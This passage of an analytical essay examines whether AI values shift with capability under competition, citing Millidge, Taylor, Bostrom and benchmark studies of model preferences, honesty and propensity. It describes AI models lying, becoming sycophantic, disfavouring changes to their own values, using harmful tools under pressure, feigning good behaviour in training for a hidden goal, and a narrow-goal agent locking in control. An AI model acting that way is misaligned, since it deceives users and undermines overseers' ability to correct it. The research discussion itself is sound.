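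Locusts are also a hand-picked example. We can imagine a rival designed to beat almost any set of values, so strategy-stealing almost certainly doesn't work against every possible agent. A real population may contain no Locusts, but selection could still favour agents that care slightly more about growth for its own sake. If successors vary in this respect, repeated selection could move a population towards Locust-like values without anyone trying to build a Locust.

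More ordinary values can also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than a rival that will do either. Whether this reduces its success depends on whether lying and stealing work, and they may not in a market where customers can check an agent's record. Bostrom noted that an agent might miss good deals if potential partners couldn't trust it, so it could have reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify that it had. Such a constraint can therefore be an advantage, but if nobody can observe it, it may only limit the agent's options, however sincere it is.

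An agent may also be willing to copy the winning strategy but object to its results. If the fastest way to grow is to run billions of suffering workers, a benevolent agent must either create that suffering itself or grow more slowly. Waiting to act on its values until the competition is over doesn't help, since the harm happens during the competition. Liberal societies have done well over roughly the last century, which offers some hope that the most competitive arrangements are also tolerable, though competition between human societies in that time has tested only a few of the arrangements that AI agents might use.

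Caring about frail dependants can put an agent at a disadvantage against an equally capable rival. An agent that wants biological humans to survive has to supply them with air and food and protect them from attack, while a rival that wants only computers can spend the same resources on growth. Keeping humans safe could take few resources if a few well-defended places are enough, but a rival may still be able to extract concessions by threatening the humans.

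Values may also differ in how persuasive they are. If an agent can gain followers by argument, values that are easy to explain or flattering to the listener may spread faster, which could favour good values or bad ones. Several of the other disadvantages could also affect agents with either kind of values, since an agent with terrible goals might be attached to fragile things or have rules of its own. These disadvantages matter most when agents with good values have more of these commitments than their actual competitors do.

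All these disadvantages come from the content of a value. Instilling a value may also take a developer extra work, often called an alignment tax, for example if training an honest agent takes extra months. Better methods could remove that extra work entirely, but an agent that refuses to steal would still be at the same disadvantage in a market where theft is profitable.

### The cost of insisting on faithful successors

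An agent that cares about the future has a reason to make sure its successors share its final goals. Bostrom treated this as one of the convergent aims, and in a sense a more fundamental one than survival. It may also hold the agent back, because the agent has to check each successor and turn down promising designs it doesn't understand, and it may hesitate to send copies far away. Agents that are content for any successors to gain power can avoid these constraints and take more risks.

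A patient agent can imitate a ruthless one now and use the resources it gains to pursue its own values later, but only if the agent that eventually uses them still has those values. Error-correcting codes can preserve a program exactly, but they don't show how to build a much more intelligent successor with the same values, because that requires changing the program. In a messy system such as a neural network, the values may not be in a separate component that a designer could leave unchanged.

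In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge said that a mind spread over several light years would need years for each exchange of signals. To settle distant stars, it would have to send agents that act on their own. It might decide not to send them if it expected their values to diverge from its own, in which case a rival without this worry would take the territory.

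Whether such indifference spreads depends on how many successors inherit it. Suppose that strict agents, which insist on faithful successors, leave ten successors each, all strict, while lax agents leave twelve, some of them strict. If 80% of a lax agent's successors are lax, it leaves only 9.6 lax successors on average, and laxity dies out. If 95% are lax, the average is 11.4, and laxity spreads until about 70% of the population is lax. At that point, the strict successors of lax agents offset their higher rate of reproduction.

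Agents that produce faithful successors have more descendants like themselves, while those that relax their standards may have more descendants overall. Selection could therefore favor a high but imperfect level of faithfulness, in which case other values would keep changing. If each lax parent's successor has an 80% chance of keeping its parent's kindness, and kindness never returns once lost, about a third of the lineage will be kind after five generations. That loss belongs to the transmission term, but each change also creates variation for selection to act on.

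The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute this argument, because minds that could compete equally well may not be equally likely to arise. An agent whose goals are hard to pass on may have trouble building a highly capable successor that shares them, even though such a successor is possible.

The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Some countries gained enormous influence through colonies that later broke away from them, and the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe. But countries differ in many other ways, and censorship can harm an economy for reasons unrelated to value drift. Among AI agents, the size of the effect depends mainly on how many resources it takes to verify a successor's values. If verification comes to require few resources, lax agents lose most of their advantage.

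The argument favours agents that don't much mind what their successors want, whether their own goals are benevolent, selfish or destructive. A paperclip maximiser that wants all its successors to make paperclips is at a disadvantage, just as an equally strict benevolent agent is. This makes it harder to fix human values in place for billions of years, but it also makes a universe full of paperclips less likely.

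### Competition as a source of cooperation

Competition can favour good values as well as penalise them. Millidge argued that competition produced most of what people call human values. Humans evolved under harsh competition, and groups whose members helped one another had an advantage over isolated individuals. Affection encourages this help and anger at cheats protects it. Cultures later turned these drives into teachable ideas such as duty and justice.

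Millidge also doubted that intense competition makes every competitor alike. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete for the same sunlight and nutrients in a fairly uniform ocean. Part of the explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy becomes less successful as it becomes more common, because others specialise in countering it. If the same happens among AI agents, the coefficient d would change with the make-up of the population. However, diversity does not guarantee kindness, and the comparison is limited because plankton presumably have no values.

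The example of human evolution refutes the claim that competition always destroys good values, but it doesn't show that competition usually creates them. The same process also produced parasites and the human readiness to exploit other animals. Millidge accepted that cooperative values evolve only in some circumstances, and gave six conditions.

| Condition | Why it helps cooperative values | Prospects among AI agents |
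|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | Fails if one agent becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from dealing with others | Trade and joint work pay | Weaker if agents have single, opposed goals |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to deter or punish it | Disappears if agents can read one another's internal states |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Probably better than among humans |
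| Good communication | Agents can reach agreements | Probably much better than among humans |
| Limited computing power | Simple moral rules are cheaper than working out each case | Fails if agents can always calculate when betrayal pays |

With perfect monitoring, AI agents might cooperate more than people do but hold fewer values that people would recognise, because they would no longer need the values that deter cheating. Agents might also merge and combine their goals instead of trading.

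The standard model of repeated dealings shows why memory matters. Two agents each earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round they meet again with probability p, and an agent that has been cheated never cooperates again. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − p) points on average. Cheating at once earns 5 + p/(1 − p), because the cheat gets 5 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperation earns at least as much as cheating whenever p is 0.5 or more.

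This calculation doesn't require either agent to care about the other. A selfish agent with a long enough future can behave just as well as a kind one, so strategy-stealing also lets selfish agents copy kind ones. If they copy accurately, kindness brings no advantage of its own. Kindness can bring an advantage if other agents can see the difference and prefer partners who will stay loyal even when they could gain from betrayal. It can also bring one if working out when to betray takes more effort than being loyal. Very capable agents may need little effort to work this out, which would remove the second advantage, although they may also be better at inspecting one another.

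Commenters on Millidge's talk objected that a society of cooperating machines need not include humans. Corporations keep agreements and protect their reputations, but a world containing only corporations would contain nothing most people care about. One commenter also worried that people are easy to exploit. Their habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them works fairly well among humans, but might fail against selfish agents that can copy themselves quickly.

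The objection is strong because humans may not meet Millidge's own condition of roughly equal power. If they have little to offer AI agents and little ability to punish them, the benefits of cooperation give those agents no reason to treat humans well. Millidge suggested that brain-computer interfaces might let people take part in an AI society on better terms. He also recommended making as many AIs as possible at least roughly aligned, so that they would band together against the occasional paperclip maximiser. Hostile agents would then be at a disadvantage while they were rare, but a mostly hostile population would offer no such protection.

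### Values that are neutral, costly or advantageous

These arguments determine the sign of d under certain conditions, but not its size. Estimating the size requires experiments that measure how much particular values reduce success.

| Value | Likely effect among equally capable agents | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A goal the agent can postpone, such as filling distant galaxies with happy people | Close to neutral | The agent is patient and its successors keep the goal |
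| Spending on others during the competition | Costly | The spending brings no reward in return |
| Growth for its own sake | Advantageous | Wasteful expansion wins resources that others can't defend cheaply |
| Refusal to lie or steal | Costly, or advantageous if others can verify it | Cheating pays when nobody detects it |
| Refusal to cause suffering | Costly | The most competitive strategy causes suffering |
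| Care for frail dependants | Costly | Protection is expensive or rivals can make threats |
| Insistence on faithful successors | Costly in number of successors, but protects other values | Checking successors is difficult |
| Acceptance of correction | Costly, or advantageous if operators reward it | Operators often block strategies that would have worked |
| Loyalty to useful partners | Neutral or advantageous | Partners can recognise it, or calculation is expensive |
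| Kindness to those who can offer nothing | Neutral if postponed, otherwise costly | Nobody rewards it |

The value that is most plausibly neutral has almost no effect on what an agent does until the competition is over. But people who use AI agents today mostly want values that affect behavior immediately, such as honesty and acceptance of correction. For these values, d depends heavily on what customers and operators can observe and what they choose to reward.

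## Whether greater intelligence brings particular values

Whatever makes a mind more intelligent might also change what it wants. Caution, for example, could be more common among capable agents even if it had no effect on their success. The four arguments for such a link support different conclusions.

Suppose researchers score agents' caution from 0 to 100, and the less capable agents average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If the more capable agents average 60, average caution rises with capability, and Cov(c, v) is positive. If they also average 50 but have a standard deviation of 5, their scores vary less, and capability is informative about caution even though the correlation is zero. A direct fitness effect (a nonzero d) can exist even when capability and caution are independent.

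A narrowing would also slow later selection. The direct part of selection is d·Var(v), and if the standard deviation falls from 20 to 5, the variance falls from 400 to 25. With the same d, competition would change the average caution of the capable agents one-sixteenth as fast.

### Moral convergence

Some people expect AI to become moral as it becomes more intelligent. They think that there are moral facts, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and that an agent that knew them would want to act on them. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book on the subject, calls this argument the "motivating belief objection" to the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong wrote his paper partly to make philosophers defend this view instead of assuming it.

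One argument that greater intelligence brings particular values compares morality with mathematics. An agent that could take over the world would have to know calculus, and presumably also that there are no married bachelors. Nobody learns these truths by observation, so it would be odd if an agent could work them out but never work out that suffering is bad. Humans are a partial precedent, since evolution shaped them to reproduce but some have reasoned their way to caring about animals and distant strangers.

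The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and a believer in moral convergence would add that a sufficiently intelligent version of the man would notice that the day of the week makes no difference. Bostrom replied that the man need not be unintelligent, whether or not he is irrational, because he could still be excellent at prediction, planning and finding means to his ends.

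David Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so moral knowledge alone would not motivate an agent. It could know that stealing is wrong and feel no reluctance to steal. Bostrom also gave replies that don't depend on Hume's theory, which may be mistaken. An agent's moral beliefs might motivate it, but a stronger desire might override them. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it pursued a goal without having anything like human beliefs or desires. Even if anyone who fully understood morality would act on it, full understanding might require some ability other than skill at planning.

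These replies defend a thesis about possible agents. A better reply for actual populations is that reasoning mainly makes an agent's beliefs more coherent. An agent that finds a contradiction can remove it by giving up any of the beliefs involved, so many incompatible sets of values might survive unlimited reflection. An agent that started with strange values would probably end up with a more coherent version of them. Defenders of moral convergence answer that reasoning can also reveal new truths, as when someone realises that Tuesdays are not special. Very intelligent philosophers still disagree about ethics after long reflection, which suggests that any such truths are hard to discover at human levels of intelligence, but this disagreement is weaker evidence about minds far beyond that level.

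If the argument works, agents' values become more moral on average as capability rises. In the limit, their values also converge, because every sufficiently intelligent agent acts on the same moral facts. This would not necessarily be good for people. If the moral truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral agent might replace humans with beings that enjoy life more.

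*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a more limited argument, starting from Hume's separate point that facts alone do not imply what anyone ought to do. The post treats this as a strong reason to think a superintelligence could have an amoral final goal, but a weak reason to think it would pursue that goal amorally. Capable agents with unrelated goals might, for example, share a rule against breaking agreements. Since an agent's values include what it refuses to do, values would then be linked to capability even if final goals were not.

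### Goals that depend on concepts

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She contrasts this with the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which strange goals bring no built-in handicap. She also contrasts it with "diagonality", her name for a view she associates with the philosopher Nick Land, on which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

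Taylor objects to diagonality because the standard theory of ideal rationality doesn't specify what an agent should value. It requires an agent to update its beliefs on evidence and to choose the action with the best expected result according to its own values. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples can both do this perfectly.

She argues against strong orthogonality on the grounds that an agent has to state its goals in terms of the things it believes to exist, and its beliefs about what exists change as it learns. Chemists once believed that burning objects gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose an agent from that period wants the air to contain as little phlogiston as possible, and then learns modern chemistry. It could try to prevent fires, try to preserve oxygen, or drop the goal altogether, and the original goal doesn't determine which. Whatever it chooses,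 it will no longer have quite the same goal as a less intelligent agent that still believes in phlogiston.

An agent's goal can be written as a function U that scores states of the world as the agent describes them. To keep this goal when it changes how it describes the world, the agent needs a translation f from new states to old ones, so it can score a new state x as U(f(x)). This works well if the new description only adds detail. If the new description has a different structure, as relativity does compared with Newton's physics, the translation has to distort something, and the agent must decide what. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general solution, and she says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one.

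She suggests that paperclips seem most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence. A much simpler mind could not represent them, and a far more advanced one might find the category unnatural. If a goal were most common at middle levels of capability, a simple correlation between the two could miss the relationship.

Intelligent agents may also notice that things they had treated differently are alike in every way that matters. Taylor's examples include the views that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious and that people are far too reluctant to take fair bets. She observes that people who have thought hard about such questions accept these unintuitive conclusions more often than others do. That may be partly because people who already like this style of argument spend more time on it.

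Coherence is another value-like trait that probably rises with intelligence. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and is three pennies poorer. A very intelligent agent would tend to notice and correct such preferences, whereas a simple one may lack the computing power to make all its preferences consistent. This is a good reason to think that the form of an agent's preferences depends on its capability, but a much weaker reason to think that their content does, since a murderous agent can be as consistent as a kind one.

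Taylor also interprets strong orthogonality as the claim that the shortest program for an agent with a given intelligence and goal should be about as long as the program for the intelligence plus the program for the goal. But some goals can reuse concepts that the agent already needs for thinking, which makes the combined program shorter. If a program became twice as likely with each bit it was shortened, making it ten bits shorter would make it about 1,000 times as likely. Developers don't choose programs at random according to their length, so this calculation can't predict a real population. Still, training may well favour goals that reuse existing concepts.

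Another of Taylor's arguments raises a problem for measuring values. Suppose one agent thinks a flood has a 10% chance and counts the harm as 100, while another thinks it has a 20% chance and counts the harm as 50. Both expect a loss of 10, so they will pay the same amount for a wall that prevents it, and this choice doesn't show which of them cares more about floods. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too, though she considers this weaker than the argument about coherence. An agent might keep its values separate from its beliefs, so that evidence changes only the beliefs. But a researcher could easily mistake better predictions for different values. If a more capable model stops buying flood walls, it may care less about floods or it may have learned that they are rare.

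Wei Dai replied in a comment on the post that AI alignment seems as important as ever so long as mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values. This seems right, because obliqueness implies that average values shift with capability and perhaps that their range narrows somewhat, but not that they move towards human values.

It also doesn't show how large the shift is. Taylor guessed that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, but admitted that it was unclear what question she was answering. Statisticians can represent a correlation as the cosine of an angle. Taylor did not propose this reading, but under it 3 degrees would be a correlation of 0.999, and capability would predict values almost perfectly. Even if something like this were true of superintelligent minds, it might not be true of existing models, which have all learned from human writing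 and may share most of their concepts.

### Beliefs chosen to serve goals

In Taylor's argument about concepts, an agent becomes more intelligent and then has to revise its goals. Selection could also shape an agent's picture of the world and its goals together, because both contribute to its success.

This argument depends on a distinction between revealed and internal goals. A revealed goal is one an outside observer can attribute to something because of how it persists or spreads. In this sense every animal has the goal of spreading its genes, and even an ice crystal has the goal of growing. An internal goal is one the agent represents in its own model of the world. Animals want food, warmth and company, but only humans have ever thought about genes.

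An agent can only have internal goals that it can represent. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid places that are too hot or cold, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. Selection favours internal goals that help an agent achieve its revealed goal, along with a model of the world that lets the agent represent those internal goals. If so, the same pressures produce both intelligence and internal goals. This offers some hope for AI alignment, because training would only produce agents whose beliefs and goals fit the training process, and these are a small fraction of all possible agents.

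However, the worm is a poor counterexample to the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's strong form already makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute, so the example refutes only a naive version in which any mind could have any goal. Defenders of the argument can reply that even a superintelligence is smaller than the world it lives in and has to simplify it, so some goals will be too complicated for any agent. But a goal that no agent can have doesn't distinguish capable agents from less capable ones. The worm also suggests that the range of possible goals widens as intelligence increases. Capability and values would then be dependent, but greater intelligence would allow more varied values instead of making them converge.

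Joint selection can make capability and values correlate even when neither causes the other. Suppose that two developers each build half of a population. The first works hard on both capability and caution, so 80% of its agents are highly capable and 90% are cautious, compared with 20% and 30% of the second developer's agents. Suppose also that capability and caution are independent among each developer's agents. In the whole population, 78% of the highly capable agents are cautious, compared with 42% of the others. An observer who already knew which developer built an agent would learn nothing about its caution from its capability. The correlation would be negative if the developer with the more capable agents were the less careful one.

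It is less clear how far training determines an agent's internal goals. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* adopts a similar principle, that we should expect an AI's motivations to produce behaviour that gets those motivations selected. But several quite different theories of AI motivation satisfy this principle. An AI that behaves in ways training rewards might have a collection of habits that suit particular situations, or it might have an almost arbitrary long-term goal and behave well in training because that serves the goal. A language model could also learn a pattern of behaviour and explain it in whatever terms were convenient, without forming one set of beliefs to support it.

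Joint selection gives reason to expect average values to shift in whatever direction the pressures on capable agents favour. It can also favour an internal goal directly, if that goal makes an agent more successful than others of equal capability. It gives stronger reason to expect that agents' behaviour will become less varied than that their final goals will.

### The cost of keeping a narrow goal

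*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, defends a version of Land's view. As the essay presents it, Land's view is that selection turns instrumental aims, such as survival and resources, into final goals, and that the highest of these is intelligence itself because it improves all the others. The essay accepts that strange minds are possible but argues that a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, would not last among agents that improve themselves and compete in complex environments.

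The essay's main reason is that a narrow goal takes a lot of work to keep. A paperclip maximiser has to learn enough physics, economics and strategy to win, while keeping a coherent idea of a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes. It must still treat paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it acquired the goal by accident. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue general power directly.

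Some of these burdens fall on every competitor, since even an agent that values intelligence for its own sake has to learn physics and defend itself. An accidental origin is also a weak reason to abandon a goal. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and most go on loving them anyway. The remaining burdens are keeping track of what counts as a paperclip and rejecting useful changes to the agent's motives. The first could become trivial. If it takes 100 units of computing, that is 10% of a budget of 1,000 units but only 0.01% of a budget of a million. The second could be larger, though an agent might accept most improvements to its motives for now, as long as it returned to making paperclips later.

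*Orthogonality is Expensive* summarises a different argument, from Millidge. A system that can pursue any goal equally well needs fully general intelligence, which takes an extremely large amount of computing. A specialised system needs less because it can work out recurring patterns once and reuse the results. Most designs will therefore fall between the two extremes, with abilities that suit some goals better than others. This is a good reason to expect abilities and goals to be related, but it doesn't favour Land's conclusion. If specialisation reduces the computing needed, an agent that only ever makes paperclips may be able to make them with less than a general thinker would need.

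The essay also cites human history as evidence that narrow drives become broader when they are connected to general intelligence. People evolved to find food, mates and status, and they ended up building particle colliders and devoting their lives to chess. This is fair evidence for that claim, but chess players, monks and animal-rights campaigners have not converged on a desire for more intelligence. Human goals seem to have become more varied, and people still care a great deal about food.

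To its credit, the essay lists findings that would count against it:

- More capable models keep their literal training targets when their understanding of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals and don't drift towards keeping their options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to rigid, narrow ones in complex environments.
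- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs.
- A single dominant agent fixes a narrow goal in place before selection can act on it.

Researchers could test part of this argument today by having narrow agents compete against open-ended ones, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a narrow goal and a complex environment. One commenter found the argument plausible but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

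The essay treats early lock-in as the strongest objection. An agent with a narrow goal may only need to gain control of everything once, if it can then prevent rivals from appearing. The essay argues in reply that permanent control would require great intelligence, because the agent would have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it couldn't fully model. That is probably true, but an agent can use intelligence for these tasks without valuing it for its own sake. The Price equation also weakens the reply. With only one agent, values don't vary, so the selection term is zero and competition can't remove the narrow goal. Selection could resume if the agent's descendants came to have different goals, so the outcome depends on how faithfully the agent can copy itself.

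Another commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. The commenter argued that small AI agents could copy themselves quickly using almost no resources, and could take useful mechanisms from competitors far more reliably than animals can, so a huge number of simple, varied agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the universe, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

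The answer works only if the intelligent agents have the resources to do this. Suppose large agents replace the computing they use and gain another 10% each week, while small agents gain another 20%. If each kind starts with half the computing, the small agents will have about 99% of it after a year, even though any one large agent can do things that no small agent can. In the terms used earlier, b would be negative, and any value more common among capable agents would become rarer as a result. But greater intelligence has sometimes given access to resources that simpler competitors could not reach at all, as it did for humans. Whether it gives agents an advantage will depend partly on how many such resources are left to find.

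The essay's central claim is therefore that valuing intelligence directly increases fitness (a positive d) and that narrow goals directly reduce it (a negative d). If this were right, competition would also narrow the range of values over time. A correlation between intelligence and values could appear even sooner, because agents that want to become more intelligent will work harder at it. None of this would favour human values, and the essay accepts that the winners might be dangerous and indifferent to whether people survive.

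It gives no estimate of d, and none of the other three arguments gives the size of the effect it predicts. The size greatly affects how soon anyone would notice. If agents that valued intelligence left 10% more successors than the rest and copied themselves exactly, they would grow from 1% of a population to half of it in about 48 generations. With an advantage of 0.1%, the same change would take about 4,600 generations.

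## Comparisons of values across existing AI models

Researchers can look for a link between capability and values by scoring many existing models on both. The results depend heavily on what they count as a value. Some preferences become more alike as capability rises, but tests of willingness to misbehave have given mixed results. Several well-known safety scores mostly measure how much a model knows.

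### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each pair several times, with the options in both orders, so that a habit of picking option A would cancel out. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program to select the ones likely to be most informative.

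The researchers then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly a model favours it. Models don't always answer the same way, so the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μx with variance σx². The chance that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, with Φ(0) equal to 50% and Φ(1) to about 84%. If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

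Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and measured how similar each pair of lists was. The lists were more similar among models with high scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than among models with low scores. They also grouped each model with the four models with the closest MMLU scores, and the spread of utilities within these groups fell substantially as scores rose.

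This narrowing violates independence even if each outcome's average utility is the same at every capability level, because knowing that a model has a high MMLU score makes its preferences easier to predict.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values grow alike because developers train the models on much the same data. If so, the result is weak evidence that intelligence itself leads to particular values, since a capable model trained on very different text might not share them. Their comparison includes no such model, so it can't settle this.

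Part of the convergence could also come from noise. Suppose two weak models have identical underlying preferences, but those preferences account for only half the variation in their measured utilities, and the rest is random. Their utilities will correlate at about 0.5. If the same preferences account for 90% of the variation in two strong models, the correlation will be about 0.9. Similarity would then rise with capability even though all four models have the same underlying preferences. Comparing two halves of each model's answers would show how much of the effect is noise.

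For some values, the average also changed with capability. More capable models more strongly disfavoured outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, but their preference for non-coercive power showed no trend. They also more strongly disfavoured changes to their own values. To test this, the researchers added outcomes describing a future in which the model's preference between two things had reversed, and checked whether the model disfavoured larger reversals more.

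If capable models are less likely to accept correction, competition on capability will make acceptance rarer, as in the earlier example of 1,000 agents. But the models were answering questions about hypothetical futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Coherent preferences and similar preferences

The same study found that larger models contradicted themselves less. The chance of finding circular preferences, like the earlier ones for apples, bananas and cherries, fell below 1% for the largest models. This finding is separate from the one about similarity, because two models can each be consistent and still have opposed values. For example, one might always rank kindness above wealth, while the other always does the reverse.

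Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied a stricter test of coherence. They wrote seven versions of each statement they took from Mazeika and colleagues' set, strengthening the feature that made it worth choosing from each version to the next. After checking for flawed sequences, they kept 100. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers a statement to an alternative should still prefer it after an improvement, so the share of comparisons in which the model chooses that statement should never fall from one version to the next.

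Across sixteen configurations of ten models, the pass rate on this test ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, step-by-step reasoning raised the pass rate at every size, but the middle-sized model was the most coherent with or without it. Without reasoning, the smallest model (Nano) passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one (Mini) 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. With reasoning, the rates were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, passed 60% of the time.

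Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Their test is also limited, because a model that ignores the improvements entirely will pass it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates were flat across the seven versions. It did recognise the improvements, since it agreed with the intended order at least 98% of the time when it compared two versions of the same statement.

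These results are good evidence against the claim that coherence simply comes with scale, at least among recent models. They don't affect the finding about similarity, because Ajayi and colleagues didn't measure how closely one model's preferences resembled another's. But the results make it less clear that a fitted utility represents a stable value.

### Moral judgments

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found both a shift in the average and a narrower spread. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Takemoto put similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 270 million to a trillion parameters, and measured how much changing each of nine factors, such as age or species, altered a model's chance of sparing someone.

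Larger models were closer to human preferences, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance, but a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the distance by only about 21%. Larger models also seemed to vary less around this trend, though Takemoto judged this from the graph. Noise may again explain some of the shift, because a model that answered at random would have an effect of zero for all nine factors, and so would be some distance from human preferences despite having none of its own.

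*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite trend on a different test, which used 116 short moral scenarios that researchers had already given to a representative sample of Americans. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than the Americans did. Within each provider's range, the larger and more capable models differed more from the Americans.

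Both findings could be correct, because a model's answers can match most people's on car accidents but put less weight on loyalty than people do. Together, the findings make it hard to defend any simple claim that models' values become more human, or less human, as capability increases. They still count against independence, because in both cases average values change with capability.

Political preferences vary less across models. Mazeika and colleagues compared models on 150 proposals for US policy and found that they clustered tightly, in line with earlier reports that language models lean left. Where nearly all models agree, knowing a model's capability can add little to what an observer already knows about its values, and selection has little variation to act on.

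### Truthfulness as a value or a skill

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports correlations between models' scores on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. HellaSwag, which Amin uses as a measure of reasoning, tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday situation. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Across the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.989, so models that did better on HellaSwag tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. Among larger models from the Llama, Falcon and OPT families, the correlation was above +0.78.

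Amin infers that each family has a critical size at which the relationship changes sign. For Pythia, the estimate is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends beyond the largest Pythia model. A correlation of −0.989 is weaker evidence than it looks because the eight models differ mainly in size, and any two scores that change steadily with size will correlate almost perfectly across them.

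The data can't support the title's suggestion that small models lie and large ones stop. A small model that has only learned to predict text may repeat popular errors more often as it gets better at imitating people, and a larger one may have learned enough to avoid them. TruthfulQA can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake because it doesn't separately establish what a model believes. Amin also reports a correlation of +0.72 across 34 leading models between a test of software repair and a test of graduate-level science, but neither test measures truthfulness.

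Earlier evidence also suggests that TruthfulQA mostly measures a skill. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each model, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated rank correlations between this score and a range of safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer behaviour.

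| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | +0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding biased guesses | −0.37 |
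| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A model needs knowledge to do well on ETHICS or TruthfulQA, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. *Safetywashing* classes the correlations between capability and the last two tests as low, because developers can't present greater capability as greater safety if more capable models get worse results. But a negative correlation is as much evidence against independence as a positive one of the same size. The correlation of −0.67 on the sycophancy test is strong, and it means that the more capable chat models of 2024 tended to be more sycophantic.

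The combined capability score may be a proxy for model size. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that general factors of this kind often are. In *Safetywashing*, the correlation between sycophancy results and training compute was also −0.67. Customers choose a model for what it can do, and a small model can be better at a task than a large one, so an association with size may not be the one that matters for competition.

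### Honesty apart from knowledge

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. They gave a model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They then asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way, to establish what it consistently believed. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, whether or not that belief was true.

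Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often. Among leading models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, compared with 28% for Llama 3.1 405B and 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper attributes such differences largely to developers' design choices and fine-tuning.

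The honesty score still partly reflects capability, because it counts every response that isn't a lie, including cases where the model has no consistent belief. Suppose a weak model has consistent beliefs about 50% of the facts and a strong model about 90%, and each lies about 60% of the facts it has beliefs about. The weak model lies in 30% of all cases and the strong one in 54%, though they are equally willing to lie. A fairer comparison would count only the cases where each model has a consistent belief.

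### Willingness and ability

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove differences in ability. They gave each model a task and two simulated tools for completing it. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the model was explicitly warned about using the harmful one. Up to twelve messages then put the model under increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline or less computing power. Each model's score was the share of scenarios in which it used the harmful tool.

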